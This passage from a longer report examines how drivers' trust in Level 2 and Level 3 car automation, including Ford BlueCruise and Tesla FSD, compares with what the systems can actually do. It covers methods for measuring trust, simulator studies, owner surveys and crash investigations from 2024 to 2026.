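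Fog blurs the camera's image, so the software may not register a red light. If it doesn't, the car will neither slow down nor sound a warning. The engineering statement leaves out this likely behaviour, although it follows from the camera's limitation.

The driver has to take over before the junction, because waiting to see whether the car brakes leaves too little room to stop. At 30 mph, a car braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs 30 metres to stop. A driver who watches for braking to start at that point, and takes 1.5 seconds to react, uses up 20 of those metres. That leaves 10 metres, and the Highway Code gives the braking distance at that speed as 14. Many Warwick participants found that they had stepped in too late when they used the stop button.

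The finished instruction might read: "In fog thick enough for fog lights, take over before you reach traffic lights. The camera may miss a red light, and the car will then drive on without slowing or warning you."

The instruction leaves out that the car stops correctly at 95% of red lights. If each light is independent, a driver who ignores the instruction has about a 60% chance of seeing the car stop correctly at ten red lights in a row, and may conclude that the warning was exaggerated. Adding "the car will usually stop" would be more accurate but might tempt drivers to wait and see whether it does. How to word the warning and which limits to tell drivers about are questions for teaching.

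### Learned driving and software updates

Ford's engineers chose the 65 mph threshold, so Ford could have printed it in the manual. A system that learns to drive from examples may have no such threshold. Jan-Pieter Paardekooper, quoted in TNO's *Is it safe for self-driving cars to hit the road yet?* (2024), said that an AI system could learn from examples of human behaviour in traffic but could not derive the traffic rules from them or reason about situations it had never encountered. Newer models may do better than he described, though FSD's behaviour on Belgian cycle streets in 2026 fits his description.

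A limit of such a system is mostly a measured rate of failure, and the reason for the failures may be unknown. Zheng's car once obeyed a school-zone speed limit in the evening, long after school hours. Knowing about cameras would not have helped anyone predict that. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that drivers of black-box systems generalise from a few encounters and may infer that the car can do more than it can.

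Reasons for some of FSD's behavior are still available. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, explains that FSD may match the speed of other traffic when the speed limit it has detected is uncertain or inaccurate. This may account for part of the speeding in Brussels, and drivers could use the information.

HORIBA MIRA sets measurable requirements for learned components, such as how reliably the software must classify objects, and checks that the training and test data cover the relevant conditions. Engineers then test the component alone and in the whole vehicle, and monitor it in service. This produces statements like the one about red lights in fog, which a maker can translate for drivers even if nobody can explain each miss.

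Such a statement holds only for the software the engineers tested. The RDW approved version 2026.3.6 of FSD (The Next Web, 2026) while Elon Musk was already describing a version 15 with ten times as many parameters. The new model may cross Zheng's bridge smoothly and go wrong somewhere else, and only repeating the tests would show this.

Even a simple setting can change between drives. In November 2026 the RDW approved an update that cuts the maximum margin above the speed limit that European drivers can set in FSD from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). According to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026), the margin also returns to zero whenever the car starts, and the update applies to cars with Tesla's HW4 hardware. An accurate statement of limits may therefore need a date, a software version and a hardware version. The Belgian tests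 predate this update, which may have reduced the speeding, but a lower margin does not help much if the car mistakes a 30 zone for a 50 zone.

A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry defended FSD as "a learning system" that adapts over time, and said the driver remains fully responsible. But if the system keeps changing, the driver needs to be told after each change what to watch for.

### Whether the ODD can inform the public

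Khastgir thinks that standards for the ODD can help users as well as engineers, creating a state of informed safety by establishing a technology's capabilities and limitations and explaining them to its users. Common attributes would help a buyer, because two makers who both advertise a motorway system would each have to say whether it works in rain and how heavy the rain can be.

But an ODD defines where a system should work without describing what the car will do there. *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems*, published in 2024 by WMG, Khastgir's department at Warwick, acknowledges part of this gap. It lists the ODD under "engineering safety" and treats "communicating safety" as a separate task, carried out through public events and education. It also says that road transport still lacked a standard for specifying behaviour, which the British standards body was then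 preparing. The instruction about fog has to describe behaviour, because its most important part is that the car may drive through a red light without warning.

PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 also don't match the cars people own. They are standards for automated driving systems, and a Level 3 car can monitor many of the boundaries itself. Drivers of Level 2 cars have to supervise even inside the ODD, where Ford's system has its stationary-vehicle limit and FSD has trouble with school zones. These drivers can use the ODD only to decide whether to switch the system on. To help them supervise it well, a maker also has to publish the known weaknesses, each with a condition the driver can see and an action to take.

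## Measuring trust and comparing it with capability

Once testers know that a car may drive through red lights in fog, they can find out whether drivers expect it to. They need a measure of drivers' trust in that situation, a measure of the car's performance in it, and a way to compare the two. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty measures of trust, from questionnaires to brain recordings. They also found that researchers most often used a scale they had made up themselves, as the Warwick team did. This practice makes it hard to compare results across studies.

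### Questionnaires

The most popular published questionnaire is a checklist by Jian and colleagues from 2000. People rate twelve statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable", and five express suspicion, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers usually reverse the scores on the five suspicion statements and average all twelve. According to Kohn and colleagues, critics have found that the checklist is less sensitive than some other scales and that its scores are biased towards trust.

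The trust measure registers large differences in performance. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025), 90 people read about a self-driving car that had performed either well or badly. Average trust was 4.55 for the good car and 2.95 for the bad one. The scores also predicted whether people said they would use the car, although nobody rode in one.

The twelfth statement, "I am familiar with the system", could mislead anyone testing a briefing. It correlated only weakly with the rest of the checklist (0.33 to 0.39), and a briefing is bound to make people more familiar with the car. If their answer rose from 2 to 5 and nothing else changed, their trust score would go up by a quarter of a point.

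A later questionnaire by Moritz Körber avoids this problem by scoring familiarity separately. Its 19 statements also cover the system's reliability, how well people understand it, its developers' intentions and trust itself. A tester can therefore see whether teaching improved understanding without raising trust, which would be a good result if the car's automation is poor.

These questionnaires usually produce one set of scores for the whole car. The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving, by Holthausen and colleagues, instead has six statements about a single event. Drivers rate how much they trusted the automation in that situation, whether they would have driven better themselves, and whether the car did well enough for them to do something else. The other three cover the risk, the car's judgement and its reaction.

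In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) used this scale with 42 students who watched videos of a simulated Level 3 car. The car handled 95%, 80% or 70% of the last twenty situations, depending on the session, and the ratings followed these percentages closely. But participants gave each rating after seeing what the car did, so they were partly rating its performance. Someone who confidently expects the car to stop at a red light will still give a low rating after watching it drive through, and that rating will look well calibrated. Researchers have to ask before the outcome to find out what drivers expect.

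### Ratings during the drive

A twelve-statement questionnaire is too long to fill in while supervising a car, so researchers often ask a single question instead. In the simulator study behind the dataset *TRUCE-AV* (2025), participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 on a console after each event or uneventful stretch, giving ten ratings on the first drive and seven on the second. An even simpler method is to have people report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

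Repeated ratings show when trust changes, unlike a single questionnaire at the end. But they interrupt the drive and may make people think more about trust. Walker and colleagues advise researchers to use a single question only when there is no alternative. McGrath and colleagues offer a compromise, a three-statement version of the checklist covering confidence, reliability and trust. It distinguished a good virtual assistant from a bad one about as well as the full version did, but they have not tested it on a car.

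### Behaviour

Researchers can also record when drivers step in, how often they check the road, and how much attention they give to something else, such as a game. They can do this without interrupting anyone, and this behavior is more closely tied to safety.

Some evidence suggests that drivers' gaze reflects their trust. In a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues, drivers who reported more trust in a highly automated car monitored the road less often. A 2019 study by Francesco Walker and others found the same pattern, with the more trusting drivers paying more attention to a secondary task.

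But people also rely on automation for reasons other than trust. Kohn and colleagues note that busy people may leave a task to the system because they have no attention to spare, while people are more inclined to rely on themselves when the stakes are high. People with too little to do may check the system to stay occupied. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can both decide to rely on a system while having very different attitudes to it. Trust ratings and reliance generally rise together, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023), but the strength of the link varies widely.

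Trust is also harder to infer from behaviour with Level 2 driver assistance, because drivers are supposed to watch the road however much they trust the car. A driver who trusts the system but follows the rules looks just like one who distrusts it. Playing a game breaks the rules at Level 2 but may be reasonable at Level 3.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

A simulator experiment shows how hard it is to interpret a disagreement between subjective and objective measures of trust. In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) analysed videos of 25 drivers in eight near-collisions at junctions and motorway merges. An experimenter in a linked simulator drove the other vehicle so that it nearly hit them.

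The car behaved identically for everyone, but the instructions differed. The researchers told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel, a foot over the brakes and their eyes on the road. They told the Level 3 group that the simulator would do all the driving, but that drivers should be ready to take over if it prompted them. The researchers scored where drivers had their hands around the time of the collision alert, from 1 (both hands resting off the wheel) to 5 (a hand at the top of the wheel), and took a higher score to mean less trust.

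The Level 2 drivers averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 drivers 2.45, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). The groups' scores on two trust questionnaires, one of them Jian's, did not differ significantly. Petkac and colleagues concluded that behaviour can reveal aspects of trust that questionnaires miss.

The simpler explanation is that the Level 2 drivers had their hands on the wheel because the researchers had told them to. The team lists obedience to instructions among the study's limitations, but discusses it in relation to the Level 3 group, who were told to be ready.

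The questionnaire results were also closer to the hand-position results than the title suggests. The Level 3 group scored slightly higher for trust on both questionnaires (3.70 against 3.56 on Jian's and 8.53 against 6.88 on the other), and the hand positions differed in the same direction. With 25 people, a difference that misses significance could still be real.

Comparisons between individual drivers give the best evidence that hand position and reported trust measure different things. Drivers who held their hands higher did not generally report less trust. In the Level 3 group, they reported less *distrust* (a correlation of −0.65), the opposite of what the scoring assumes. This result may be due to chance, since the team tested several correlations in a small group, but it gives little support for inferring trust from hand position.

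Other research is also divided on whether reported trust matches behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites one study that found a strong relationship between the two and others in which they did not match, including one whose researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox". In the video experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, participants' ratings followed how well the car was doing, but their decisions about taking over did not. Those decisions depended on whether the first ten videos had shown only successes or only failures. With only the ratings, researchers would have concluded that people had adjusted well.

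### Signals from the body

A car that could sense trust directly would not have to interrupt the driver with questions. In *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022) recorded heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements while students played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car. The students rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. The researchers then trained a program to predict from the recordings whether each rating was at least 5.

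The program was right 81.6% of the time, but 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings were 5 or more, so always guessing "trust" would have been right 78% of the time. The team preferred another measure, the F1 score. The program's F1 score was 89.1%, but always guessing "trust" would have scored about 88%. The fairest test used equal numbers of high and low ratings. The program scored 74.8% on it, compared with 50% for guessing, so the recordings did contain some information about trust.

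It is less clear what the program was detecting. Higher skin conductance went with more trust in this experiment, but with less trust in the 2019 gaze study. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that students who trusted the car may have enjoyed Tetris more. If so, a program trained on their data might have learned partly to detect excitement about the game.

Facial expressions don't seem to be an easy alternative, judging by the simulator study *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025). Even with a perfect sensor of trust, calibration would still require the car to estimate its own capability in the situation ahead.

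### Why trust and failure rates share no unit

Suppose a driver scores 5 out of 7 on Jian's checklist, and tests show that the car stops at 95% of red lights in fog. As with the Warwick ratings, subtracting one number from the other would be meaningless, because the checklist covers integrity and suspicion as well as reliability. The failure rate also depends on what the testers count, since one failure in twenty foggy red lights might be one in several thousand kilometres of ordinary driving.

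How much a driver should trust a system depends on the consequences of a failure as well as the failure rate. A 5% failure rate might be tolerable in a system that parks the car at walking pace, but in one that responds to red lights, it is a good reason for the driver to take over every time.

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, report that researchers usually get around this problem by giving people systems of different reliability and seeing whether trust rises and falls accordingly. This avoids the need for a common unit, but it tests only the direction of change. They note that someone could have low trust in a nearly perfect system and slightly more, but still low, trust in a perfect one.

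A tester can also ask drivers for a prediction in the same unit as the test results: "If this car approached 100 red lights in fog, at how many would it stop without your help?" If a driver answers 99 and the measured figure is 95, the gap is 4 percentage points. This measures a belief about performance, which is only one part of trust, but a briefing tries to change such beliefs, so the question is worth asking alongside a trust scale.

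### Calculating the gap

A tester can calculate four figures from a driver's predictions for several situations. Let *T* be the number of successes out of 100 that the driver expects in a situation, and *C* the number measured in tests.

- The signed gap is the average of *T* − *C*. It is positive if the driver expects too much overall.
- The absolute gap is the average size of *T* − *C*, ignoring the sign.
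- The correlation between *T* and *C* shows whether the driver expects more successes where the car really does better.
- Resolution is the slope of the line that best predicts *T* from *C*, which is their covariance divided by the variance of *C*. A slope of 1 means that expectations change as much as capability does.

An invented driver shows why one figure is not enough.

| Situation | Car succeeds (*C*) | Driver expects (*T*) | Gap |
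|---|---|---|---|
| Following motorway traffic | 95 | 70 | −25 |
| Entering a roundabout | 80 | 65 | −15 |
| Stationary car ahead | 20 | 60 | +40 |

The signed gap is zero, so on average this driver's trust matches the automation's capability. The correlation is high, at 0.94, because the driver has put the three situations in the right order. But the absolute gap is about 27 points and the slope is only 0.12. The driver knows that stationary cars are the hardest of the three, but not how much harder they are.

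The absolute gap weights all errors equally, although expecting too much of the automation when a car is stopped ahead is far more dangerous than expecting too little in ordinary traffic. Testers should therefore also publish the gap for each situation. They should calculate the figures for each driver before averaging, or one person's overtrust may cancel out another's undertrust.

### Asking the engineers

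Early in development, there may be no test results to compare with drivers' expectations. Walker, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Do engineer perceptions about automated vehicles match user trust?*, used engineers' judgement instead. They studied a Renault Twizy that a Dutch research programme was converting to drive itself around a university campus. Three of the programme's engineers looked at bird's-eye views of nine urban situations and rated from 1 to 5 how reliably the finished car would handle each.

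Sixty-two students and university employees then faced the same situations in a driving simulator. The simulation paused just before the car had to respond to each one, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how sure they were that the car would handle it. Because of the pause, they could not base their rating on how the car handled that situation.

Users were significantly more confident than the engineers in two situations, a junction with a crossing truck and a hill where oncoming traffic might be hidden. They were significantly less confident in three, which involved a bus, a pedestrian crossing and a roadblock. Confidence did not differ significantly in the other four.

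The published medians give an average signed gap of −0.11 points on the five-point scale and an average absolute gap of 0.56. The signed figure is smaller because the medians differ in five of the nine situations, but in opposite directions that partly cancel out. The engineers' median was 4 in every situation except the junction, where it was 3, so capability varied too little to test whether trust follows it. The correlation of −0.125 is therefore weak evidence that users had no sense of where the car would struggle.

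Ratings from three engineers are also an unreliable standard. The published median and spread for the roundabout are possible only if the engineers gave ratings of 1, 4 and 5. One of them thought the car could not handle it safely, while another thought it would do so perfectly. Users' trust there counts as in line with the engineers' judgement because it matched the median of 4, even though the engineers disagreed about the right level.

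Users also rated their general trust in automated vehicles before the session and in this one afterwards, and the average rose from 4.13 to 4.36 on a seven-point scale. Between the two ratings, they took a five-minute automated motorway drive and approached each of the nine situations, but the simulation always paused before the car had to deal with it. General trust scores can evidently rise without users seeing how the car handles the situations that matter.

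Walker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knew the car's real reliability, and that more engineers would have made the comparison stronger. The method is still useful for finding misunderstandings before road tests. Both groups answer almost the same question on the same scale, which is closer to a common unit than most studies have.

### Counting interventions

Testers can use drivers' behaviour instead of trust scores. If they know which situations the car can handle, they can count how often a driver steps in when necessary and how often when not. These counts depend on how well the driver can tell the two kinds of situation apart and how readily they step in when unsure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, separates these two influences.

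The theory assumes that each situation gives the driver some sense of danger, usually stronger when the car is about to fail, and that the driver steps in when this feeling passes a personal threshold. Let *H* be the share of necessary interventions the driver makes and *F* the share of harmless situations in which they step in anyway. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then:

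- discrimination, written *d′*, is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- the criterion, or threshold for acting, is −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A lower criterion means the driver is readier to step in. Two hypothetical drivers have each faced 100 situations, 20 of which required them to act.

| | Stepped in when needed | Stepped in when not needed | *d′* | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | 18 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 2.4 | −0.07 |
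| Driver B | 12 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 2.2 | 0.85 |

The two drivers discriminate about equally well, and with this many situations the small difference in *d′* could easily be chance. Driver A is much readier to act, and that difference in criterion is too large to be easily explained by chance.

Mehrotra and colleagues found that the most common behavioural measure of appropriate trust was the percentage of decisions in which people either followed the system when it was right or overruled it when it was wrong. B does slightly better on that measure, with 90 correct decisions to A's 88. But B also failed to act in eight situations where the car needed help, compared with only two for A.

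Suppose that B attends a briefing on the car's limits and afterwards adopts A's criterion but discriminates no better than before. B would then step in at about 18 of the 20 dangerous situations, which is a gain in safety, and at about 12 of the 80 harmless ones. The briefing would have made B more cautious without teaching B anything about when the car fails. Better understanding would raise *d′*, and B would then make more necessary interventions for the same number of needless ones.

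The theory also shows how strongly the Warwick points scheme rewarded caution. If 20 of 100 situations were dangerous, someone with A's discrimination would earn the most points with a criterion of about −1, which would mean stopping the car needlessly in about 35 of the 80 harmless situations.

The method has practical drawbacks. Each driver must face many situations, because a handful of hazards per ride is too few for a stable estimate. If a driver steps in every time or never, *z* is infinite and the tester has to adjust the counts slightly. A simulator can produce 20 failures in an afternoon, but drivers who experience that many may become more ready to intervene than they would be on a real road, where failures are rare.

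### How many drivers a test needs

Crashes are the most convincing outcome and also one of the hardest to study, because each person either crashes or doesn't. Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in the crash rate from 58% to 42%, like the one in Warwick's better car, by comparing a briefed group with a separate unbriefed one. They want an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two crash rates and *p* as their average, the number of people in each group is:

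*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.58 and *p*₂ = 0.42, this comes to about 152 people per group, or 304 in all. A study with two groups of 12, the size of Warwick's high capability group, would have little more than a one in ten chance of detecting a fall from 58% to 42%. Detecting a drop as large as the one in Warwick's low capability group, from 100% to 38%, would take only about ten people per group.

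Researchers who cannot recruit 300 people can use an outcome that varies by degree, such as how far from the hazard the driver brakes, which provides information about every driver, including those who narrowly avoided a crash. Having each person face several hazards also helps, but 30 people who each face ten hazards provide less information than 300 people who each face one, because one person's reactions tend to be similar.

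### A minimum test plan

To test whether a briefing calibrates drivers' trust, researchers need a comparison group that takes the same drives in the same car. This group should get an equally long briefing on an unrelated topic, such as the seats and sound system, so that the groups differ only in what they know about the automation's limits. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random and tell both groups that the car will stay the same throughout. If both groups improve equally between drives, the likely explanation is practice.

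The drives should include situations the car handles well, limits that the briefing covered and limits that it did not. Drivers should be able to work out some of the untaught limits from the briefing's explanation. For example, people who have learned that fog blurs the camera's image could drive in heavy rain and in light drizzle. If they step in when necessary in the heavy rain and leave the car alone in the drizzle, they have understood something about cameras, but if they step in everywhere, the briefing has only made them nervous.

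On some drives, the simulation should pause before each outcome so that people can predict how often the car would succeed. On the others, it should run uninterrupted while the researchers record gaze, interventions and the distance left when the driver acts. The researchers can then calculate the gap and the resolution from the predictions, and *d′* and the criterion from the interventions. Following Walker and colleagues, they should also state how they think trust and reliance are connected in their experiment and what they count as a situation.

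Finally, both groups should return after some weeks of ordinary driving and repeat the test with new examples of the same limits, without another briefing. A test straight after the briefing shows what people remember for a few minutes, but an owner may not meet a stationary car on a motorway until months after reading about that limit.

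## How drivers' trust follows capability and where it departs from it

Drivers' trust in an automated car changes as they watch it perform well or badly, and in simulators this takes only minutes. Ordinary driving gives them much less evidence, because a car may work perfectly for months before the driver has to intervene.

### Trust after a failure

In 2020, researchers at Ulm University in Germany published two simulator experiments on how trust develops during a first drive with an automated car. In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris while a Level 3 car drove them along a motorway. The simulation paused after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres so they could rate their trust from 1 to 7. Everyone also had to take over when the car signalled that it had reached a limit. For 16 participants, the car malfunctioned about halfway through, gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at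 the roadside by itself.

Among people who saw no malfunction, trust rose from 4.88 at the start to 5.72 after the seventh manoeuvre. The first takeover lowered the average for the whole sample from 5.52 to 5.28, but one manoeuvre later it was back at 5.52. The malfunction lowered trust from 5.69 to 5.06, and it then recovered to 5.74. (The researchers used a slightly longer questionnaire just after the malfunction. The other group's ratings also dipped there, by 0.11, so the questionnaire may explain a little of the fall.)

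At the end, people whose car had broken down once in 37 km trusted it about as much as people whose car had not, which makes the recovery in trust look less like good calibration. Their trust may be reasonable, since the car had parked itself safely without anyone having to intervene. But it also suggests that a few minutes of smooth driving can outweigh a recent failure.

Trust did not recover from the second takeover before the experiment ended. In the group without a malfunction, it fell from 5.72 to 5.12 and then to 5.02. The planned handover lowered this group's trust about as much as the malfunction had lowered the other group's, although the car was working as its designers intended.

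The second experiment tested whether information could prevent such a fall. Of its 47 participants, 23 experienced a malfunction. Twelve of them had learned beforehand that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, can confuse the sensors, and had experienced a malfunction in a practice drive. The other 11 knew only that the car would switch to a safe mode if something went wrong. Trust among these 11 fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered to 5.55, while the informed group's trust barely changed, going from 5.75 to 5.67 and then to 5.83. Across the whole sample, people who had heard about malfunctions did not start the drive with significantly less trust than those who had not.

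This supports informed safety, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The fall was significant in one small group and not in the other, which does not establish that the two groups differed. The informed group had also rehearsed the malfunction, so the experiment cannot show whether telling them about it would have been enough. In addition, the car announced its malfunction and dealt with it, unlike a car that misses a red light in fog.

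In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) measured drivers' behavior as well as their stated trust. They recruited 40 people with little or no experience of automated driving and told them nothing about the system's limits. Each person took three drives of about 15 minutes in a simulated Level 3 car, with YouTube on a tablet beside them. Participants rated their trust aloud eight times per drive and wore eye-tracking glasses.

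The first drive was sunny and the car drove well. On the second, there was heavy rain, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers threatened to halve participants' pay if they drove badly. (Everyone got the full amount in the end.)

| Average per person | Sunny, reliable drive | Rainy, drifting drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
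| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three differences are statistically significant, and trust and behaviour changed together, which they often don't. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the rain, the drifting and the money. The drifting was also a loss of capability, so people may have been responding to the car's performance as much as to the danger.

On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. These failures came early in the drive for half the participants and late for the rest. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that was not significant. In the early group, trust was rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it kept rising until it had fully recovered.

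Drivers' monitoring of the road dropped back as quickly as it had risen, though Ebinger and colleagues had expected it to stay higher for a while. Drivers may have returned to their videos while they still said they trusted the car less than before, but the team cautions that it cannot tell from its data whether attitude and behaviour recover at different speeds.

The team wants to help drivers regain their trust sooner, because a driver who avoids a working system loses its benefits. That makes sense if the fault has gone, as it had in the simulator, but a driver on a real road has no way of knowing whether it has. If a car swerves twice and then drives normally for ten minutes, its driver would be wise to stay suspicious for the rest of the journey.

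### The same cruise control, described three ways

People's expectations of a system also affect how they react to its failures. In 2013, Beggiato and Krems published an experiment in which 51 people read one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One description was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway, with the same cruise control, three times in six weeks.

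Trust grew steadily among people who had read the correct description. It also grew, from a lower starting level, among those who had read about imaginary problems. But trust kept falling among people whose description had left out the real problems.

All three groups used the same system, so its capability cannot explain why trust rose in two of them and fell in the third. Trust seems to have followed the difference between what people expected and what they got, as it may have done in the Warwick experiment. The result also differs from the one at Ulm, where the car malfunctioned once and then worked, whereas here the cruise control's limits remained throughout.

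Over the six weeks, the other groups' mental models moved towards those of the correctly informed group. Drivers learned about the omitted problems by experiencing them and gradually stopped believing in the imaginary ones. But they also tended to forget problems they had read about but not experienced.

That last finding is a serious problem for anyone who wants to inform drivers. A driver who has read a false warning and one who has read a true warning about something rare can both drive for months without anything happening. Forgetting the warning is sensible if it was false and dangerous if it was true, but neither driver can tell which it was from their experience on the road.

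Beggiato, Krems and two colleagues followed this up in 2015 with a study of 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. Each drove a real car on the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km.

### What a clean record can tell a driver

A driver needs far more than 185 km to learn how often a good system fails. If a system fails once every 5,000 km on average, the chance of no failure in any one kilometre is 4,999 in 5,000. The chance of driving 1,000 km without a failure is therefore (4,999/5,000)^1,000, or about 82%.

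Out of 1,000 new owners, about 819 would finish their first 1,000 km without having to step in, 164 would have to step in once, and 17 would have to do so more than once. If their trust levelled off at 185 km, 96% of them would have reached that point without seeing a failure. Most of what their friends heard about the car would also be praise.

The table gives the share of drivers who would have seen no failure, for this system and for two others.

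| Distance driven | One failure per 500 km | One per 5,000 km | One per 50,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 14% | 82% | 98% |
| 5,000 km | almost none | 37% | 90% |
| 15,000 km | almost none | 5% | 74% |

Drivers can quickly learn from experience that a system is poor, but they need much more experience to tell a fairly good system from a very good one. A driver might think it equally likely that the car fails once per 5,000 km or once per 50,000 km. After 1,000 km without a failure, the driver should raise the probability of the better figure from 50% to only about 54%. Few people would be so cautious after several weeks of commuting without a failure. This problem gets worse as manufacturers improve their systems, because drivers have to travel further to find out what can still go wrong.

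The calculation assumes that failures occur at random, but many depend on location, like the Australian Tesla's weaving on one bridge. A driver who has used the automation only on motorways may never have seen it fail, but still have no evidence of how it handles roundabouts.

A fleet covers far more miles than any individual driver. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's customers took five years to drive 1 billion miles hands-free. A single driver covering 10,000 hands-free miles a year would need 100,000 years. Ford can learn about rare failures from its fleet, but an owner will usually have to hear about them from someone else.

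### What owners know and believe

Owners' knowledge is about as patchy as the arithmetic suggests. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) summarises several surveys. In a 2009 survey by Dickie and Boyle, 42% of owners of adaptive cruise control knew about all three limitations the survey mentioned. In a 2021 survey by DeGuzman and Donmez, 47% of owners still had misconceptions about the system. Some thought it would have no difficulty approaching a stationary vehicle, the situation in which the Ford in San Antonio failed.

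Speed thresholds seem especially hard to guess. In a simulator study that Huang and colleagues cite, 24 drivers had a basic understanding of lane departure warning, which alerts drivers who stray out of their lane. Twenty of them wrongly believed it worked at any speed.

DeGuzman and Donmez also compared knowledge with trust. Among people who did not own such systems, those who understood them better trusted them less. Experience with the systems appeared to weaken this connection. Owners may judge a system by their own trips, most of which went well, and give less weight to what they know about its limits. But people who like a technology are more likely to buy it, so owners may have been more trusting from the start.

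Huang and colleagues surveyed 287 users of driver assistance in China, about half of them Tesla owners. The users rated their familiarity with their systems at 8.2 out of 10 on average, but they averaged 60 out of 100 when tested on 49 statements about what the systems can and cannot do. Scores on the limitations alone ranged from 15 to 92, so a single briefing would be too basic for some users and too advanced for others.

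Of the 287 participants, 27 (9%) fell into a group with a relatively strong understanding of cruise control and lane centring. The researchers formed the groups by comparing participants with one another, so the 9% understood the systems best in this sample, but the rest did not necessarily understand them poorly. The sample was young and 91% male.

A more direct sign of overtrust comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. In 2022 it surveyed about 600 regular users of three driver assistance systems, all of which require constant supervision. It found that 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as were 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

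The gap between 53% and 12% is too large to blame on drivers in general. Part of it may be because Super Cruise lets people take their hands off the wheel, while at least the common version of ProPILOT Assist did not. Marketing and the kind of person who buys each car may also contribute. People can also be comfortable with something without believing that it is safe, so some of the 53% could have known that they were supposed to watch the road.

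Drivers' knowledge of a system seems to affect how they behave. Dickie and Boyle found that owners who were unaware or unsure of their cruise control's limitations were more willing to use it where it would not work properly. In a simulator experiment by Gaspar and colleagues, drivers with a better mental model of the cruise control reacted faster when it missed an object ahead.

All of these surveys predate 2025, and the cars have changed since. A belief that was wrong in 2021, such as that the system can handle bends, may be true of a car on sale now. Anyone repeating the surveys would have to score each answer against the respondent's own car and software version.

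### Reading the crashes of 2024 to 2026

The clearest official findings of overtrust on the road concern BlueCruise. In March 2026, the NTSB concluded that drivers' overreliance on the automation contributed to two fatal crashes, the one in San Antonio and another in Philadelphia eight days later. In Philadelphia, a Mustang Mach-E hit cars stopped on the highway, killing two of their drivers.

The two cases are less alike than the shared finding suggests. The San Antonio driver was distracted, whereas the NTSB found that the Philadelphia driver failed to respond to the stationary cars because he or she was impaired by alcohol. A drunk driver can miss a stopped car without any mistaken belief about radar, and a briefing on the 65 mph threshold would not have helped that driver that night. The stationary cars were also a difficult hazard. Moments earlier, another driver had swerved around them,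 lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

A crash in Texas shows how easily people can see overtrust where there was none. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy at more than 70 mph, crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software on, but NTSB investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026).

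That finding comes from a preliminary report, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). It establishes that the driver pressed the accelerator, but not why. He could have mistaken one pedal for the other, or not understood that the accelerator overrides the software, but these are guesses. Anyone collecting evidence about trust would do better to wait for the car's data, because drivers who have just hurt someone have a reason to blame the software and may sincerely misremember what it was doing.

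That October, a Tesla hit a highway patrol car in California. Two people were injured, according to Viviani (2026), in *Dashcam*. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that the driver told the authorities he had fallen asleep with the car in self-driving mode. As in Katy, this is the driver's own account of what the software was doing, so the same caution applies.

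Other people do seem to have slept while their Teslas drove. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show this, 17 of them posted in 2026, according to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from the office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois. He cited the videos in a letter asking the government to act.

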